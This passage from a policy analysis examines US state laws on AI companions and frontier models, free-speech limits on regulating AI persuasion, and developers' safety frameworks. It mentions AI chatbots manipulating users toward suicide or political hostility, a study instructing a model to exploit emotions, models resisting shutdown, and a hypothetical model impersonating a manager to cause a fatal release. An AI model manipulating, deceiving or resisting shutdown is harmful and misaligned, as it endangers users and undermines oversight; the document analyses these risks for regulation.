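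New York's AI companion law was part of the state budget and took effect on November 5, 2025, six weeks before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* prohibits providing an AI companion without a protocol that makes "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. The New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice that the user "is not communicating with a human". The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours after that.

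Both duties apply whatever the user's age. Attorney General Letitia James enforces them, and the fines help pay for suicide prevention, according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025). James said companies must make sure their products "do not manipulate or harm" people.

These laws require the company to interrupt a conversation at certain points but don't regulate the rest of it. They would apply to the chatbot that talked 60 users into suicide, a case that probably falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. They would allow a chatbot to spend months turning a lonely user against a political party, as long as it kept reminding him that it was a machine.

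### Texas's ban on intentional manipulation

Texas Governor Greg Abbott signed House Bill 149 on June 22, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to *Texas 89th Legislature*, a summary by the law firm Jackson Walker. The section headed "Manipulation of human behavior" in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage a person" to physically harm themselves, harm somebody else, or commit a crime. The section protects people of every age and applies to developers of every size.

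Only the attorney general can sue. He must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem, and the company pays nothing if it does. Otherwise the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that could have been fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that could not, plus up to $40,000 for each day a violation continues. The law presumes that a company used reasonable care and protects it from liability when someone else uses its system for a forbidden purpose.

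The ban is narrow because it requires intent. It would give little help to families like Sewell Setzer's, since a company whose chatbot drifts into praising a user's suicide plan did not intend that. It covers someone who builds a bot to recruit bombers or to goad depressed strangers into self-harm.

Even so, the words "encourage" and "criminal activity" may cover speech that the First Amendment protects. If climate activists built a bot that urged supporters to block a road next month, they would be encouraging a crime, but *Brandenburg* lets a state punish such speech only when the crime is imminent, so a leaflet with the same words would be protected.

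The Minnesota Supreme Court considered the same verb, "encourage", in *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014). William Melchert-Dinkel, a nurse, had posed online as a suicidal young woman and urged strangers to kill themselves. The court held that the state could punish people for assisting a suicide but not for encouraging or advising one. A Texas judge would not have to follow that ruling, but a challenger to the Texas law would cite it.

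Texas lawmakers partly anticipated the problem. Under HB 149, courts must not read the law as imposing any requirement that adversely affects anyone's rights, "including the right of free speech". A judge could use that clause to confine the ban to incitement that the state may already punish. That would probably save the ban, but developers would have to guess what it adds to existing law.

The bill as introduced had a second manipulation clause, according to a copy from the Texas Legislature. The clause's heading referred to manipulation that circumvents "informed decision-making", which describes much of what people fear from persuasive AI. But the clause would only have barred AI systems from intentionally using deceptive trade practices, as an existing Texas consumer statute defines them. Lawmakers may have dropped it from the final law because of free speech, because business objected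 or because it repeated the older statute, but the two texts don't show why.

HB 149 also weakens the idea that the censorship objection rules out any law on manipulation. Texas's Republican-led legislature had earlier tried to stop social media companies from removing users' posts, but it still banned AI manipulation that leads to violence, self-harm or crime.

### Chatbots and children in 2026

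Newsom signed Senate Bill 1119 on September 10, 2026. Its short name, Adam's Law, refers to Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who killed himself in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI. OpenAI publicly supported the bill on the day Newsom signed it, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

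Adam's Law replaces SB 243's duties to minors with much stricter ones, most of which start on July 1, 2027. As National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains, companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to a child that it is conscious, simulating romantic interest, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, discouraging breaks or using flattery "disproportionate to the context". By default, a child can use the chatbot for an hour at a stretch and two hours a day. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, and families can sue over actual harm.

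The ban on flattery was broader in the June draft, which banned "excessively sycophantic" replies, meaning those that validate a user to keep her engaged and are likely to impair her "autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". That is close to a general definition of manipulation. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, objected that the ban was too vague, invited censorship and might violate the First Amendment. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition asked for a list of specific conduct instead, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). Staff suggested a clearer definition, and the final law has the narrower wording about praise and flattery. Unlike in the record of SB 53, opponents here objected to a clause on manipulation on free-speech grounds, and legislators then rewrote the clause but kept it in the law.

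The committee's staff had not mentioned free speech in their analyses of SB 53, but this time they gave it more than two pages. They reasoned that nobody chooses the words a language model generates, so its output is not a human message. They concluded, quoting Sunstein, that if an AI acts on its own, "it can be stopped, consistent with the First Amendment".

They overstated the support for this. They listed Volokh, Lemley and Henderson among scholars who broadly agree, although those three think users' right to receive a model's output protects most of it. They wrote that the judge in the Setzer case rejected Character Technologies' First Amendment defence, when she only declined to accept it at an early stage. They also said the bill mostly covered things that would probably be illegal for an adult to say to a child. That is true of urging suicide, but not of flattering a child or asking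 her to stay a little longer.

A committee that believed this in 2025 would have had little constitutional reason to leave persuasion by an autonomous model out of SB 53. But staff wrote it nine months after SB 53 passed, about a bill for children, so it is not evidence of what they thought earlier.

Adam's Law also requires a company to assess a chatbot's risks to children before releasing it and to document how it will reduce them. The Ninth Circuit had already blocked a similar rule in California's children's code. California can argue that a chatbot company is judging its own product, whereas the children's code required platforms to judge other people's posts. Whether or not that argument succeeds, legislators knowingly took the same kind of legal risk that a persuasion item in SB 53 would have carried.

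New York went further on October 28, 2026, when Hochul signed a law that lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features". A company may not offer them to a user unless it has checked that the user is an adult. In the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), the list includes:

- output suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has emotions;
- flattery or sycophancy;
- output framed as the chatbot's "personal opinions or emotional appeals", even if the user asked for it;
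- the use of health information or personal matters that the user mentioned more than 12 hours earlier;
- encouragement to keep conversations secret or to avoid seeking help.

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers nearly any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive replies, except those used only for tasks such as customer service. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and a court can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it.

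The rule on opinions comes closer to restricting AI persuasion than anything else in either state's laws. If a 17-year-old asks a chatbot whether she should support a carbon tax, it may set out the arguments, but it may not give its own opinion or plead with her. The rule applies to both sides of the question, which would help the state rebut a claim of viewpoint discrimination. But because it also covers opinions on matters such as a favourite novel, the state would find it harder to show that the law is narrow.

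Engadget's *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law* reports that Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the Assembly, was also a sponsor of this law. So within a year of the RAISE Act's signing, one of its sponsors was willing to restrict a chatbot's opinions and emotional appeals, at least when the user was a child.

### Challenges so far

No court appears to have ruled on a free-speech challenge to any of these five laws, and the two strictest have not taken effect. But a fight over New York's new law looks likely. Atkins (2026) reported in *NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids* that business groups called the law unconstitutionally vague and too broad the day after Hochul signed it. In Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, asked "where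 ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

Judges have blocked laws on children and social media in Arkansas, Louisiana, Ohio, Tennessee, Georgia and Texas, according to National Law Review's *Indiana Social Media Law Faces First Amendment Challenge*. On November 4, 2026, Google, Meta and TikTok sued over a California law against addictive features for users under 16, which Newsom had signed on the same day as Adam's Law. Meta argued that the state may not override its "editorial judgments" about users' posts, according to *Google, Meta, TikTok sue to block California youth social media law* (2026).

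The social media cases concern posts that users wrote and platforms arranged. A chatbot company cannot claim to be passing on other people's speech, and courts have not yet decided whether a model's output is anyone's speech. The chatbot laws may therefore survive where the social media laws failed. The lack of lawsuits so far is weak evidence that they will, because the required notices cost little to provide and few companies want to go to court to avoid having a suicide protocol.

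### What makes these laws easier to defend

The five laws have some features that would help a state in court. A clause on mass political persuasion would lack most of them.

| Feature | Where it appears | Would a clause on mass political persuasion have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Protects minors | SB 243 in part; both 2026 laws | No, because voters are adults |
| Requires intent to cause harm | Texas | Only if it covered deliberate deception alone |
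| Aims at specific physical harm | All five, at least in part | No |
| Regulates the product's design | Both 2026 laws | Partly |
| Tells people they are talking to a machine | SB 243, Adam's Law, New York's 2025 law | It could |

Courts readily accept protecting children as a compelling interest, but they do not always relax the other requirements of strict scrutiny. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state had not proved that the games caused harm. A Louisiana judge applied the same principle to social media in 2025, holding that a state has no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed", according to Biometric Update's *Online safety laws in US face powerful pushback from Big Tech’s legal* (2025). In *Free Speech Coalition v.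 Paxton* (2025), the Court applied a more lenient test, intermediate scrutiny, and upheld age checks on pornographic websites. Unlike pornography, political argument is speech that even teenagers have a strong claim to hear.

Requiring intent answers the worry that people will keep quiet for fear of breaking the law by accident. It also brings the law closer to laws against fraud and incitement, which states may punish. It would not save a general ban on political persuasion, since every campaign intends to change votes. Lawmakers would have to ban intentional deception instead, which would leave honest persuasion legal however powerful it was.

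**Physical harm.** Texas can distinguish its law from Vermont's in *Sorrell* by saying that it objects to the suicide or assault that follows the persuasion, not to the persuasion itself. A judge can agree that those are harms without taking a political side. A changed vote harms only the side that lost it, so a state regulating election persuasion would have to point to another harm, such as voters' deception or loss of trust in elections. Judge Mendez has already shown how hard it is to write a law against those harms that treats both sides equally.

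A state can ask for intermediate scrutiny of a two-hour daily limit on chatbot use, because the limit applies whatever the chatbot is talking about. A ban on flattery is different, because somebody has to read the reply to know whether it flatters. A court may also block a rule that the state calls a design rule. A federal judge blocked an Arkansas law on addictive algorithms and, according to NetChoice, which brought the case, found that the law was not narrowly tailored. A state could limit how chatbots use personal information in political conversations, as New York does for children in all conversations. But the Vermont law that the Supreme Court struck down in *Sorrell* also limited the use of personal data to tailor messages.

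**Disclosure.** "You are not communicating with a human" is short, true and uncontroversial, as *Zauderer* review requires. New York's warning label for social media is legally riskier because it says that heavy use "may be associated with significant mental health harms". The Straits Times' *New York sued over law requiring social media ‘warning label’* reports that NetChoice sued over the label on November 13, 2026, calling it the state's "preferred message", and that a federal judge had blocked a similar Colorado law a year earlier.

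California already uses the machine notice for politics. Senate Bill 1001, passed in 2018, makes it illegal to use a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them and influence their vote. The law covers the election campaign described earlier if the campaign hides the fact that a machine is writing. But a notice tells a voter only that she is talking to a machine, not how good the machine is at changing minds. An item on persuasion in SB 53 would have required the developer to find that out.

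### The European Union's list

The European Union published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI on July 10, 2025, two days after Wiener put his list into SB 53. The code's safety chapter requires developers of the most advanced models to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, so some of the companies that SB 53 covers have agreed to assess manipulation for Europe, where they cannot invoke the First Amendment.

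The difference is weaker evidence for the free-speech explanation than it looks, because it has several other possible causes. The code helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, whose definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole and sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars of damage. The Act also bans some manipulative AI outright, so the code's drafters, unlike Wiener, had that reason to include manipulation. Independent experts wrote the code for regulators, and companies choose whether to sign it, whereas Wiener needed the votes of a majority of legislators and the signature of a governor who had vetoed his previous bill. Europeans also have a legal right to free expression, although their courts let governments restrict it more. Comparing one European code with two American laws that share a definition cannot separate the effect of the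 First Amendment from these other causes.

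## Explanations other than free speech

The companies that signed the European code also publish lists of severe risks, and in mid-2025 few if any of those lists included persuasion. Wiener and his sponsors may have listed the dangers that leading developers already tested for. They may have thought the evidence on persuasion too thin, or found that its harms didn't fit a law that focuses on deaths and financial losses. Any of these reasons could have kept persuasion out of SB 53 even without the First Amendment. But concern about free speech could also have led to each of them, for example if developers avoided the subject because it was politically contested.

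### Developers' own lists

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI graded models from "low" to "critical" in four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. By April 2025 its recent models had reached "medium" on persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The company dropped the persuasion category that month.

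The new version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to cause at that scale or cost with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" but didn't say which ones they fail. It defined a severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. SB 53's threshold is far lower, so a risk too small for OpenAI to track could still meet it.

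OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It pointed to its ban on using its products to manipulate political views, its investigations of influence operations, and its support for bills in Florida and California on tracing the origin of AI-made content. Its support for those bills means it does not oppose every state law in this area.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had not even moved persuasion to its research categories, where it put nuclear weapons and other risks that it can't yet measure well. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider social and regulatory issue. OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid holding back a product. Under the old rules, it could not release a model that still scored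 "high" after safeguards, and one more step up on persuasion could have led to that score. OpenAI didn't give this as a reason, and there is no direct evidence for it.

Mowshowitz had valued the persuasion category in OpenAI's framework partly because other developers' frameworks lacked one. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025.

By contrast, Google DeepMind then added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, which Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced on September 22, 2025, in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. Such a level is a point at which a model could pose severe danger without safeguards. A model reaches this one if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result. They said the addition built on the company's research into how generative AI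 manipulates people. A company representative told Axios that it had also developed new tests (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The California Senate had accepted SB 53's final text nine days before the announcement.

Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the level but labels it exploratory. The same update added lower warning levels for weapons and for models that might undermine human control, but not for manipulation.

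Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Its *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) listed the risks its new framework covered: cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control. A later Anthropic description of the same framework adds harmful manipulation. Either the company revised the framework after December 2025 or the announcement omitted that category.

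OpenAI has brought the subject back, but only in the document it writes for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It announced the framework on May 28, 2026, to meet both California's law and the European code (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI could not leave manipulation out, because signatories of the code must always include it among the risks they identify (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Identification*, 2025). The framework covers influence operations and election interference. It sets out three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control, but none for manipulation, which OpenAI calls "exploratory". The company thinks monitoring after release will usually work better than testing before it.

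| Date | Developers | SB 53 and its predecessor |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | OpenAI tracks persuasion | |
| February 2024 | | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI drops persuasion | SB 53 is before the Senate |
| July 2025 | | Wiener puts the list into SB 53 |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation | SB 53 passes and Newsom signs it |
| December 2025 | Anthropic announces its SB 53 framework without naming manipulation | |
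| April 2026 | Google DeepMind keeps manipulation as an exploratory level | |
| May 2026 | OpenAI covers manipulation for regulators, without tiers | |

The drafters borrowed from developers. In July 2025, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection justified their amendment on capability thresholds by calling them "ubiquitous" in the industry. They quoted Google's warning that its models might soon help with serious cyberattacks and a similar OpenAI warning about biological weapons. They also noted that Anthropic had recently used the same $100 million revenue cutoff they were proposing.

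All of this concerns how companies should report. Staff didn't cite any company's framework as the reason for the list of risks, and the list doesn't match the frameworks closely. For example, murder, assault, extortion and theft were not categories in OpenAI's framework, and OpenAI later put them under loss of control. Wiener also can't have copied OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion, because SB 1047 left persuasion out while OpenAI was still tracking it.

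A looser influence from company practice is more plausible. A bill that turns existing practice into law, as Anthropic said SB 53 would, is easier to pass than one that makes companies invent new tests, and tests for persuasion were not yet standard in mid-2025. On that reasoning, Wiener had little to gain from adding persuasion, whatever he thought of the danger.

Free-speech worries could have shaped the companies' lists too. OpenAI dropped persuasion three months after Trump's order against federal censorship, and its phrase "societal level" could be a polite way of saying that a company shouldn't judge political arguments. The phrase could equally be literal, and OpenAI did not mention free speech among its reasons. Google DeepMind's decision is evidence against political fear as the main cause, since the company added manipulation two months after the White House told a federal agency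 to remove misinformation from its guidance on AI risk.

### The evidence on persuasion

When the committee's staff wrote that chatbots can persuade better than people, they cited a trial by Francesco Salvi and three colleagues, which first appeared in 2024. Participants debated online for a few minutes with either another person or GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Half of the opponents received personal details about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with a proposition before and after the debate.

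With the personal details, GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than a human opponent. In the published version, with 900 participants, it raised the odds that people would move towards its side by 81.2% (with a margin of error from 26% to 161%). When one opponent was more persuasive than the other, GPT-4 won 64.4% of the time. Staff wrote that chatbots persuade better "particularly" when they have personal information, but in this trial GPT-4 had no statistically clear advantage without it.

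*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues released in July 2025, reports a much larger test. In three experiments, 76,977 people in Britain talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and a better prompt made it up to 27% more persuasive. Model size and personal information about the participants mattered less. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

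That finding about size is a problem for any frontier-model law. If special training makes a model more persuasive than scale does, a campaign could take a model below the computing threshold, train it to persuade and fall outside both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Adding persuasion to the list would then cover the biggest companies but perhaps not the most persuasive systems. The study can't be the reason persuasion was originally left out, though, because it came out in the same month that Wiener put the list into SB 53, and SB 1047 had omitted persuasion the year before.

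*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, a preprint that Hackenburg and colleagues released in June 2026, tested models against stronger opponents than the ordinary participants Salvi's team had used. The models out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving money is an action, so it is stronger evidence of persuasion than a changed answer on a survey.

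*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine Google DeepMind studies of manipulation, with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Researchers instructed a model to exploit people's emotions and weaknesses to influence their decisions, for instance about simulated investments or dietary supplements. The model was least effective on health, and success on one subject did not predict success on another. King cautions that people may behave differently outside the laboratory.

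An election differs from these experiments in ways that mostly weaken the effect. Researchers pay participants to finish the conversation, while a campaign has to find voters willing to start one. The effect also fades, with roughly 40% of the change remaining after a month in the 2025 study. Rival campaigns can use chatbots too.

Suppose that 10 million people vote in a state and a campaign gets 500,000 of them to talk to its chatbot. If 2% of those switch sides, 10,000 people change their votes and the margin moves by 20,000, or 0.2 percentage points. That would reverse only a very close race, but a campaign that reached five times as many voters with the same success rate could move the margin by a full point. The most important figure is how many people will talk to a campaign's chatbot at all, and none of these experiments measures it.

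When legislators wrote SB 53, they had decent evidence that chatbots could change opinions in a test and almost none that they could change an election. That would not have justified leaving persuasion out, because the evidence for the risks they did include was no better. On biological weapons, the committee's staff relied on a classroom exercise at MIT in which students with no specialist training used chatbots for an hour and got the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and advice on making them, though no one made any. On chemical weapons, the staff cited a drug-design system that researchers had altered to seek out toxic molecules, which was not a frontier model. On loss of control, they began with a video game in which an AI-controlled boat learned to drive in circles to collect points.

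In April 2025, OpenAI judged that its best models could not yet pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity, even without safeguards, though it expected that to change soon. But it rated those models as already at "medium" on persuasion.

Lawmakers can reply that they considered what happens after a model has its effect. If a model helps somebody make and release a pathogen, deaths follow directly, while a model that changes people's minds could cause a catastrophe only after further steps. This is a fair reason to rank weapons above persuasion, but it concerns the kind of harm rather than the amount of evidence.

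The First Amendment may still have affected how much evidence drafters thought they needed. A state that burdens speech must prove the harm in court, and California lost its case over violent video games partly because it couldn't. A legislature can require reports on bioweapons based on a forecast, with much less worry about a legal challenge. A drafter who thought the research on persuasion was too weak may have meant too weak to survive a lawsuit, though no committee document contains that argument.

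### Harm that builds up slowly

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both consider how quickly a harm would occur when they rank it. OpenAI tracks only harms that are immediate or can't be remedied. Google DeepMind recommends the same security for models that reach its manipulation level as for those that reach its cyberattack level. It says stronger measures aren't worth the loss of innovation because the harm from manipulation would have a "lower velocity" and society could defend itself. The First Amendment doesn't restrict what either company puts in its own policy, so their reasoning suggests that the slowness of persuasion would be a reason not to include it even without free-speech law.

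Persuasion causes harm slowly because it works through many people's decisions. A chatbot shifts one person's opinion a little, and she may then mention it to friends, vote differently, or do nothing. An election or a vaccination campaign goes another way only when thousands of people have done something similar, and more people have to act before anyone is hurt. Because someone could have decided otherwise at each step, a developer could deny that its model contributed materially to the result, and the denial would be hard to disprove.

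SB 53 may already cover some persuasion that causes harm quickly. If a model acting on its own phoned an engineer at a chemical plant, imitated his manager's voice and talked him into opening a valve, 200 people might die. Those deaths would come from a single incident, and the conduct would probably be murder if a human had done it. A model that spent a year convincing parents that a vaccine was dangerous might contribute to more deaths, but the law would very likely not count them. This fits the view that the law leaves out slow, scattered harm more than it leaves out persuasion as such.

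OpenAI's list shows, however, that a harm doesn't have to be direct to qualify. The company tracks AI self-improvement, meaning models that speed up AI research. Writing better code doesn't hurt anyone directly, but faster research could leave people unable to notice or control new dangers. A legislature could likewise cover the risk that a population loses the ability to tell true claims from false ones.

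California's own argument for SB 53 supports the same conclusion. The committee's staff compared the bill's reports with what tobacco companies had concealed about lung cancer, an example from Newsom's working group. Smoking kills slowly, through millions of individual choices, and no single cigarette would count as an incident, but the state could still require companies to reveal what they knew. If tobacco is the model, then a slow harm calls for early disclosure, because once the victims can be counted it is too late to warn them.

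A different threshold could therefore capture persuasion, but each of the obvious candidates has a defect.

| Threshold | Would it cover the election campaign? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and dollars, adding up the effects of a whole scheme | No | A changed vote is neither |
| Average change of opinion in a standard test | Yes, if the model scores high enough | Results vary by subject and may not hold outside the test |
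| Number or importance of the people targeted | Yes | Ordinary advertising also targets large populations |
| Covert operations that the developer detects | Only if the campaign hides who is speaking | Developers can't see how people use models on their own computers |

The July 2025 version of SB 53 had wording that would count the harm from a whole scheme together. Restoring it would help with frauds and riots but not with elections. A standard test of persuasion would avoid the need to trace harm, but King's team found that success on one subject didn't predict success on another, so a legislature would have to require tests on several subjects.

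The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, defines harmful manipulation by its audience. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, describes it as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". Including decision-makers is useful because a model that misleads one general or central banker could do great damage without reaching the public. But the definition covers influence through "persuasion, deception, or personalised targeting", and a government's anti-smoking campaign uses persuasion and often personalised targeting, so somebody would have to decide what counts as distortion.

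The last option in the table builds on OpenAI's stated preference for watching for misuse after release. California could require a developer to report any operation it discovers in which a customer used its models to pose as more than, say, 10,000 real people. A company can count accounts and messages without judging whether the arguments are good. The rule would miss honest campaigns, however effective, and anyone running a model privately. Because it doesn't require the company to set a danger threshold, it would fit better among SB 53's incident reports than in the law's list of catastrophic risks.

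A state can count deaths and dollars without judging what a model told anyone. To count changed votes or beliefs, an official must at least choose which beliefs to measure, which raises the usual objections about content and viewpoint. A drafter might therefore describe persuasion as "hard to measure" when the real problem was that any measure would be political.

Probably no one chose the threshold for that reason. The committee's staff defended the high numbers as a way to exclude small harms, and the drafting record contains no discussion of how to count a corrupted election.
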